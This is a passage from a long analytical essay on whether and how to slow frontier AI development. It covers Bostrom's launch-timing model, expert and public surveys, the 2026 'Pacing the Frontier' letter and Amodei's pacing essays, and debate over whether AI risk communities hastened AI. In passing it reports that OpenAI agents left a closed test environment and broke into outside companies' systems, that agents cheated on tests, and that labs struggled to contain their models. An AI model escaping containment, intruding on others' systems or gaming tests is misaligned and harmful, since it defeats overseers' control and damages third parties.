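This model offers only a choice between now and never. In the next one, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Call the yearly death rate m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it, and let r be the continuous rate at which the risk falls. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has dropped to

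(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. His formula then gives these results for a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

In the model, the best time to launch comes latest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because too many people die waiting for very slow research, and very fast research is soon finished. Even after the longest waits, the launch would have nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

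The answer depends heavily on m₀, the yearly death rate. The model sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so a short delay leads to far fewer deaths than the model implies. With the 0.8% rate, the 19% in the middle row falls to about 6%. Bostrom also finds that longer delays make sense if people discount the distant future or are wary of gambling with their lives. If a cure for most ageing were expected without superintelligence, he thinks it might be reasonable to wait 50 years.

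His most realistic model splits the wait into the periods before and after AGI exists. In the first, researchers can only study weaker systems. In the second, they can test the AGI itself and use it to help them, so he expects safety research to go much faster for a while. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which a leading developer uses its own lead to work on safety, but he thought that any such lead in early 2026 was only a few months.

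Bostrom says the analysis supports no particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, from secret military projects to a ban that never ends. He considers only "person-affecting" views, under which the interests of existing people count but the value of future generations does not. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse this stance all things considered.

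So Bostrom's new paper doesn't reflect a change of mind about the facts, and its moral argument isn't new either. *Astronomical Waste*, his 2003 paper, put safety far above speed, but it also noted that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance the two, because existing people might die of old age before the benefits arrived. The new paper works out the numbers for that view, and his earlier case for safety still stands for anyone who counts future generations equally.

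Critics on LessWrong objected mainly to that choice of whom to count. Jan Kulveit pointed out that people alive now also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that the calculation leaves most of this out. Another reader observed that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. A third replied that few people behave as if the distant future mattered much, and cited a survey in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it most directly. Bostrom added that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. This is true, but people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any.

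Kulveit also predicted that people would ignore the caveats and quote the paper as a case for acceleration. On 16 February, Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarised it under a headline saying that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". Bostrom has no known AI company to promote, but like everyone who is ageing, he has a personal interest in life extension. His paper makes that interest explicit and finds that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable.

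### How common each view is

The best evidence on how many safety experts hold these views is thin. *Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about what they expected from AI, what people should do about it and what mistakes the safety movement had made.

| View | Experts who expressed it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Governments should regulate AI development | 7 |
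| The existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is probably bad | 5 |
| AI development should slow down in some way | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause is bad | 3 |
| In favour of a pause | 1 |

Opinion was less polarised than the arguments between Yudkowsky and his opponents suggest. Regulation had the most support, and some people who regretted the founding of the leading companies did not call for a pause. One expert, Alex Turner, wanted AI to progress more slowly but opposed the proposals for a pause because he thought they came from panic about baseless scenarios.

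These numbers don't show which side was larger. The interviewer did not raise every subject with everyone, so the other 13 may have had opinions about a pause that they never mentioned. Even if the sample had been random and everyone had been asked directly, three people out of 17 would be consistent with anything from about 4% to 43% of the field. The interviewer instead looked for a variety of opinions and included Belrose and Elmore, two of the most active campaigners on opposite sides. Nobody from MIRI was available, which excluded some of the most likely supporters of a halt.

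The interviews also ended before almost all the events in this section. Data on public opinion is easier to find for 2025. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition, and people who have thought little about superintelligence may answer differently when a ban has drawbacks. The poll does suggest that MIRI was right to expect a sympathetic audience outside the AI risk communities, but it did not measure how opinion inside them has changed.

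## June to December 2026: AI company staff ask for the means to slow down

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, arguing that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. In June it said it would like the whole industry to be able to pause together. By early August more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help make a joint slowdown possible.

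### What Anthropic reported in June

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about AI that does AI research. According to the essay, by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

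The evidence about research is more mixed. Anthropic gives each new model a small AI training program and asks it to make the program run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. On average, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But a person set the goal, and the result was easy to measure.

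To test judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had gone off course, and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. The judge, another copy of Claude that was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For the best model from the previous November, the figure was 51%. This selection favoured the models, because the researcher had chosen badly each time. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

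This weakness limits how much AI can speed up AI research. Suppose AI does a share p of the work s times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the job would go only five times faster. This limit is called Amdahl's law. Favaro and Clark say Anthropic has already run into it, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

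They describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because AI never acquires good judgement or because chips and electricity run short. They think this is unlikely because every ability they can measure is still improving on the same curve. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI research while people choose the direction and check the results. They think the world is probably heading for this one. In the third, full recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own successors without waiting for people, so the speed of the work depends only on computing power and how quickly the systems find more efficient methods. Favaro and Clark are least certain about alignment in this future. The models might solve the problem themselves, or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might get worse with each generation until people lose control.

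Almost all this evidence comes from a company that sells the product in question. The best outside support is METR's work on the length of tasks that models can complete. A model from March 2025 could do software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A year later, models could do tasks that take a person twelve hours, so the length doubled every four months on average.

### Never alone, but willingly together

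Favaro and Clark think the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop work on frontier AI. Anthropic sets demanding conditions for using this option. Several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever secretly carried on could take the lead. Countries have verified arms treaties before, but building the inspections and trust took decades. Anthropic "expects" that it would slow down or pause if such a system existed and the other leading developers verifiably did so.

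This essay is consistent with the February decision, since a company can refuse to stop alone because its rivals would overtake it, and still want everyone to stop together. But the February decision freed the company from a promise that was about to become a burden, while the June offer requires nothing of it until somebody builds the inspection system. An expectation is also weaker than the commitment Anthropic made in 2023.

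The June essay says pausing alone would accomplish much less because it would "change who the front-runner is". As with the February decision, that change matters to the world only if the new front-runner is less careful than the old one.

In June posts that Willison (2026) quoted, AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that if the company with the best model claims to want a slowdown, it should promise not to use that model for frontier research, while giving everyone else access to it. Anthropic could do this without anyone's agreement, but it was doing the opposite. Howard himself did not want to slow self-improvement and would rather have made it available to as many people as possible.

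This rule would not stop the frontier from advancing, although Howard thought it would do so by definition. The second-placed company could use the best model to build a better one. It would then have to stop, and a third company could overtake it. The rule would spread power, as he wanted, while progress continued. His complaint about self-interest is much harder to answer, because Anthropic was asking the world for a way to slow AI development while using its strongest model to build the next one.

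### Altman after the July breach

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of outside companies. Sam Altman had argued in 2023 that getting to AGI sooner would make the final stage slower and safer. He now called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself against new capabilities. On 29 July he told reporters that he had discussed the need for this with White House officials.

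This is a real change in what he says, but by "may have to" he doesn't say when OpenAI would slow down. The company already had a policy that was supposed to specify this. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the level that OpenAI's policy calls "critical". At that level, OpenAI has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI said it had deactivated the research model involved and restricted access to it, but it had not confirmed whether the incident reached that level, so even after a serious incident, outsiders couldn't tell whether the condition in its if-then commitment had been met.

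### The letter of 28 July

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of rival companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that AI could make the future much better, but that this is not guaranteed. The leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, the statement says, and AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Industry and governments may need to buy time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. The signers therefore ask the American government to "support an international effort" to create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" when AI research is automated.

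The letter asks for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter calling for an immediate pause, but he signed this one, which asked much less of him.

Other signers included four more of Anthropic's co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Some signers had earlier helped speed up AI. John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built WebGPT, signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Ilya Sutskever, who in 2017 had wanted OpenAI to secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage", also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

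The list of signers grew quickly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, shows 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz reported 1,224 the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* put the number above 1,290 around 30 July, and Willison gave 1,324 by 2 August.

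Mowshowitz, who also blogs as thezvi, reproduced an early tally by Andrew Trask, who took the staff totals from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers on 28 July | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | about 4% |

The share of staff who signed does not measure how many agreed with the letter. It had been public for less than a day, and the staff totals rely on LinkedIn profiles, which may be inaccurate. Senior researchers seem to have signed at a much higher rate than other staff, and Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on them. The 96% who had not signed may have disagreed, been busy or never seen the letter. Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's, as one would expect from a company that recruits people who worry about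 AI.

A signature also doesn't show that somebody changed their mind. Joe Carlsmith signed, but he had written before joining Anthropic that the world needed to be able to restrain AI. Schulman and Altman are better evidence of a change because their earlier choices went against restraint.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signers also wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping and promised followers who favour acceleration that a pause would not last forever. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever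 be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now half wished they were harder.

### Soft words

MIRI was already calling for a worldwide halt, and its president, Nate Soares, went through the letter clause by clause. He called it "decent by the standards of 2024". He objected most to the opening about a dramatically better future. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, somebody would close it immediately, and nobody would start a joint statement by saying the bridge could greatly improve commutes.

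He also thought the phrase "emerging risks" was ambiguous, because a legislator might take it to mean agents that break out of tests, while a signer might mean machines that replace humanity. He doubted that "security measures" and "oversight" would do anything against an AI that was rapidly improving itself. He would have asked for the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

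Mowshowitz agreed with much of this and preferred Soares's version, but thought many fewer people would have signed the letter if it had said "stop". He considered the ambiguity deliberate and right, because people who disagree about the size of the danger can still agree to prepare for it. He also thought security and oversight help a little but are not enough.

Both men are probably right, because they judged the letter by different aims. Despite being vague, the letter showed that many insiders are worried. But its vagueness makes it a poor guide for a government deciding what to build, because a system for a six-week delay needs much less inspection than one for a ten-year halt.

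Readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether such a letter could influence the government. One who sometimes talks to policymakers said public signals from credible people make it politically safer for policymakers to act. Another thought employees mainly have power over their own managers, as when OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated, and recalled that the physicists who petitioned against nuclear weapons had little influence. This is a good reason to think the signers' own companies were a more promising target than the government. In his comment on the letter, Schulman similarly said he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

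### The share sale

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it issued these warnings. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) reported the June essay alongside the company's valuation of almost $1 trillion. In September, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

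Two suspicions don't fit the letter very well. One is that frightening claims about AI help to sell it, since a model that can almost build its successor sounds like a good investment. The other is that a slowdown protects whichever company is ahead. Employees of Google and Meta signed the letter, and they gain nothing from keeping Anthropic in the lead. Investors who pay for rapid growth also have little reason to welcome a company asking governments to limit it. The suspicions are stronger against Anthropic's own proposals, because the company can choose rules that suit it. A useful test is whether it supports a rule that would restrict it more than its rivals. Howard's rule would have done that, and Anthropic did not adopt it.

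### China and the problem of checking

American companies and officials fear that slowing down would give the lead to China. Nolan's sources said this is why the companies want a neutral, government-backed body to hold everyone to the same rules at once and check that they comply.

Katja Grace's 2022 model gives a rough idea of how reliable the checking has to be. Take the version in which building AI carries a chance p of disaster for everyone, and count that disaster as ten times worse than losing to a rival. Let q be the chance that the rival really stops. With her other payoffs unchanged, stopping is the better choice if

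q > (9 − 10p) / (100p).

If the risk of disaster is 10%, you should stop only if you are more than 80% sure that your rival will too. The threshold falls to 35% at a risk of 20%, and to 8% at a risk of 50%. So people who come to think AI is more dangerous can reasonably accept weaker inspections without trusting China any more than before. That could explain why executives who called a pause unworkable in 2023 were asking for the tools to carry one out in 2026. The formula assumes that AI is equally dangerous whoever builds it, so anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would itself be a catastrophe will want more certainty.

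In September, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic". This may be propaganda, but the offer did look one-sided from Beijing. American companies were ahead, and slowing everyone equally would have kept them ahead. Amodei also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The two governments did take a small step that month by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Dean Ball thought a deal between the two countries would be enough to begin with, which would be much easier to reach than a worldwide one.

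### From asking for tools to asking for a slowdown

American states had moved faster than Washington on AI safety laws. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), dated 3 September, came from the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws. They described recent reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies as a "warning shot to us all". They said much of the world's digital infrastructure was at risk if researchers could not reliably keep their models from going rogue.

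Nine days later, Amodei (2026) went further than the July letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which companies make their models more capable. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly aligned as those in the July breach, but more capable, could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. In July 2025 he had said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control AI, so the incidents seem to have changed his mind at least about how soon control could become a problem.

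His plan had three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Democracies would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that the heads of rival companies supported him, while policymakers had mixed reactions.

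Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because he saw little use for the extra time. The models of that period could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so he said studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He called today's models a "gold mine" for such research and thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

This answer is good for alignment research but weak for everything else. The 2023 letter also called for time to develop shared rules and independent auditors. Anthropic's own essay says that inspection systems for arms treaties took decades to build and that the world doesn't have that long. In 2023, people could have started designing ways to check on training runs without waiting for better models.

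### November

Two attacks in November came from people who thought Anthropic's conduct didn't match its warnings. In one, on 18 November, around the time of the share sale, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, including those of Max Tegmark and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, so signing didn't imply agreement about what Anthropic should do instead.

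On 24 November, Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be made safe enough for the public. Axios said both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

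Anthropic's reply is correct, and it matters when judging any claim to have slowed down. A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to write code and run experiments for the next model. Withholding it protects the public from misuse but doesn't slow recursive self-improvement.

Amodei answered the charge of racing in his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November. He wrote that by a "race to the top" he means using competition to spread good practices, not hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in those practices. He admitted that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

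Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought this admission conceded too much. He argued that Anthropic runs both races and so draws other companies into both. He believes the safety standard at the "top" is still far too low, so copying it does not make up for the extra speed. He also noted that, by Amodei's own account, a company can lead on safety from second place.

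### Has anyone slowed down?

Anthropic has slowed down slightly. It paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next one. In a passage posted on LessWrong by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

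The company will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making future models more capable. This is a short version of what Howard had asked for. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's own waiting period could also get longer.

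So "never alone" no longer describes Anthropic's position exactly. It will slow down alone by an amount it considers acceptable, and Amodei says it would stop altogether if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, the delay would use up between 12% and 23% of the lead over China.

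The six-week delay hurts Anthropic much more than it slows AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks, so the training run starts later but with better methods. The waiting period would slow AI more because it applies to one new model after another. In Lifland's model, if Anthropic kept it up, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day period would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are median estimates from very uncertain forecasts.

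Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so Amodei's focus on domestic law can't be enough. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. This is also a policy of stopping together if possible, but Lifland would stop first and negotiate afterwards, whereas Amodei still opposes pausing development.

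OpenAI's record is harder to judge. Altman said in July that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, but this does not show how much training it paused or for how long. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post claimed, without giving a source, that OpenAI had also slowed down that autumn because of safety problems, by about as much as Anthropic.

Other readers also doubted Anthropic's delay. One wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay after such a public announcement. Anthropic has now begun working with embedded outside evaluators, who offer a better check than that. If they can see how the company used its computers between November and January, they can say whether it gave anything up.

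## Did the AI risk communities speed AI up?

Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would put off dangerous AI by two or three days. Some people in the AI risk communities think these communities had already brought it forward by years. Testing that claim would require comparing what happened with a world in which nobody warned about AI, or one in which the people who warned about it never funded or joined the AI companies. Nobody can observe either world, but there are records of some of what happened.

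### How a warning can hasten the thing it warns about

The AI risk communities sped AI up most directly through money and introductions. DeepMind's founders met their first investor, Peter Thiel, at the Singularity Institute's conference. The philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the movement, writes in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* that Thiel invested $1.85 million, and that Jaan Tallinn later gave Anthropic $25 million. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) reports that FTX put another $500 million into Anthropic. With Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI, the total is about $557 million. By June 2024, according to Torres, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI and Amazon $4 billion into Anthropic, together about thirty times as much. The movement's money therefore mattered mainly because it came early, when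 few other investors wanted to fund AGI.

The movement also supplied staff to AI companies. Landau-Taylor writes that from 2015 effective altruists invited the heads of these companies to speak and recruit at effective altruism conferences. How much this sped up AI depends on what the recruits would have done otherwise. In October 2022 Oliver Habryka noted that people worried about AGI had made a very substantial share of the progress towards it. He thought this was probably because thinking about AGI all day makes people better at building it. But he also considered that the movement might simply attract clever people who are open to strange ideas, some of whom would have gone into AI anyway.

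Safety researchers also contributed techniques. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj points to RLHF and to the scaling laws, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run. He compares the researchers with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb, kept his findings quiet and urged colleagues to do the same. Szilard pushed for an American bomb only when he thought Germany was building one. To henryaj, it isn't obvious that anyone else was about to spend millions on language models, so safety researchers could have kept their findings quiet for longer. He admits that all of it might have happened without them.

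The effect of publicity is the hardest to trace. If you tell people that a machine could soon be powerful enough to destroy humanity, some will mainly hear that someone could soon build a very powerful machine. Landau-Taylor says he raised this in 2013 with two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI. Recalling the conversation twelve years later, he says both agreed that their campaign might well inspire people to speed up the research, and neither argued that the benefits outweighed this.

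Some of the early publicity aimed to speed AI up rather than warn about it. Torres notes that the mailing list Yudkowsky created in 2001, to which Shane Legg contributed, listed "strategies to accelerate the Singularity" among its subjects. If the list helped to inspire DeepMind, it had an effect that Yudkowsky wanted at the time.

### Who has said so

The best-known admission came from Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace, who ran an office in Berkeley that 500 to 600 people, including guests, had used since August 2021. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) contains the messages in which they explained why they were closing it in March 2023. Habryka wrote that the communities had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and seemed to have had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He would have felt better about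 a world without any of the three companies, though he was quite uncertain about this.

Habryka had spent almost ten years building the community he was criticising, so he had a strong motive not to believe this. But he wrote it in January 2023, after the collapse of FTX had badly damaged his trust in the people around him, and he suspected that some of his gloom came from disliking how professional the community had become. FTX can't fully explain his view, though, because in October 2022, before FTX failed and before ChatGPT came out, he had already written that one of the main effects of talking about alignment was to get people excited about AGI and interested in racing towards it.

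Sam Altman went further on 3 February 2023, writing on Twitter that Yudkowsky had in his opinion "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky got many of "us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai" (post reproduced in full in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

Altman is a good witness to the last of these claims because he made that decision. He was not at DeepMind, but Wei Dai and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credit Yudkowsky with helping to introduce its founders to their first funder. Altman's word is weak evidence that Yudkowsky did more than *anyone else*, which would put Yudkowsky ahead of Ilya Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton and Altman himself. Altman was also teasing a man who had been publicly attacking his company, and he joked that Yudkowsky might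 deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding AI up. When Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk in 2015, he argued that somebody other than Google should reach AGI first. Both accounts can be true, since Yudkowsky's arguments may have convinced Altman that AGI mattered and Google's lead may have convinced him to act.

Outsiders have made similar claims. In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen quoted Habryka's message in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* and called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists in practice. Torres thinks there would probably be no AGI race today without them. These people have little in common. Torres wants governments to stop listening to the movement, Landau-Taylor sees no reason to expect superintelligence soon, and Cowen is pleased that AI is advancing. But they all rely on the same handful of introductions, investments and remarks,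 so their agreement adds little to the evidence Habryka and Altman had already given.

### Months, years or decades

Some readers of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* tried to estimate how many years the communities had sped AI up by. One had the impression that Habryka suspected more than a decade, and asked whether this was right. The reply was that a decade on average seemed extreme, and that there was perhaps a 3% chance that the speedup was greater than that. Another reader, who was very angry about what had happened, put the average at around five years. A third had assumed that people believed in 10 to 40 years, and was surprised that anyone thought it was as little as five.

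The reader who asked the question expected less than four years, and was the only one to give a detailed argument. This reader thought that without the movement, serious work on AGI might have started ten years later but would then have gone much faster. Video game sales would still have paid for better graphics chips. As chips got cheaper, more people could have afforded to try training a large model, until somebody persuaded investors to fund scaling it up. The reader used to work on fringe AI projects for fun and was sure that many people like that would have noticed. In the reader's view, the late starters would have been just as slow only if AI had needed a long series of ideas, each building on the last.

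A simple calculation shows why sensible people can differ so much. Suppose people who believe in AGI will spend R times as much on an untested idea as people who don't, and the cost of a given training run halves every h years. The sceptics will then be willing to pay for the same run after

h × log₂ R

years. If believers will spend ten times as much and costs halve every year, the sceptics start 3.3 years later. If believers will spend a hundred times as much and costs halve every two years, the sceptics start 13 years later. Nobody knows R, because it depends on what people would have paid for something they had not seen work.

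Then the late starters catch up. If they begin ten years later, but cheaper chips let them do in six years what would otherwise take twelve, they reach AGI only four years later. As with any overhang, the four extra years come at the beginning, when hardly anyone is working on the problem, and people have half as long to react once progress begins.

### The case for a small effect

Another reader listed people who would have worked on AI even if LessWrong had never existed, including Sutskever, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis. The people on that list did much of the science behind today's models. Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network that GPT models use, and in 2017 Google Brain had more than a hundred times as many graphics chips as OpenAI.

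Altman remembers the period differently. Fortune (2025) quotes him saying it is "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to work on it. But founders tend to exaggerate how isolated they were, and in January of that year Google beat Facebook to buy DeepMind, which openly intended to build AGI. Two of the richest companies in the world were evidently willing to be associated with that goal.

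Google had the people and chips to build one giant model, but its leaders agreed to pool the company's computing power for it only after ChatGPT appeared, more than two years after GPT-3. Google would probably have waited even longer if no rival had shown that the method worked. This is the best evidence that the AI risk communities sped AI up by more than a few months, though cheaper chips make a speedup of several decades unlikely.

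The most defensible guess is therefore that the communities brought the boom in large models forward by a few years, and AGI by less. The second estimate is smaller because releasing a product a year early does not make everything after it arrive a year early. Both estimates could easily be wrong, since all this evidence concerns one company.

### Credit as well as blame

In 2026, people discussing how to recruit for AI safety argued about whether this history showed that the whole effort was a mistake. One thought that recruiting and fundraising had probably done far more harm than good so far, if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result. Another, citing Habryka's similar reasoning, replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with the safety field. This person argued that without the movement, the world would have faced the same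 dangers with less understanding and less useful time to prepare, even if AI had come later.

A later AGI could leave less time for safety research. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030, and count practical safety research only from 2017, when Christiano went to OpenAI. That gives 13 years. Now suppose that without the movement AGI would arrive in 2034, but nobody would worry about it until they saw a model as good as GPT-4 in 2027, which would leave seven years. (All the dates in this example except 2017 are invented.) Hinton and Bengio became alarmed in 2023 after seeing what the latest models could do, so it is reasonable to assume that scientists would have noticed the danger without LessWrong's help, but late.

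The argument is a good reply to anyone who wishes the movement had never existed, but a much weaker defence of particular decisions. Open Philanthropy could have paid for safety research without giving OpenAI $30 million, and safety researchers could have studied GPT-2 without pushing for GPT-3. The benefits of the field justify those choices only if the field needed them.

One participant in the 2026 discussion similarly thought some recruiting was predictably very good and some predictably very bad, and suggested judging it by where it sends people. By this test, recruiting does harm if it sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and good if it puts them in jobs where they mainly help others understand what is happening. The test is sensible but hard to apply to publicity, because the same essay may persuade one reader to study alignment and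 another to found an AI company. Cowen thinks AI safety work and AI progress are inseparable in any case, since nobody pays for safety unless AI is advancing.

Another reader had expected AGI to come from finance or a company like Facebook, with no interest in safety, and considered it a clear win for the communities that DeepMind and OpenAI were ahead instead. By 2026 the comparison favored the companies less, because their own staff were asking governments for help to slow down.

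### Ngo's theory of self-defeating movements

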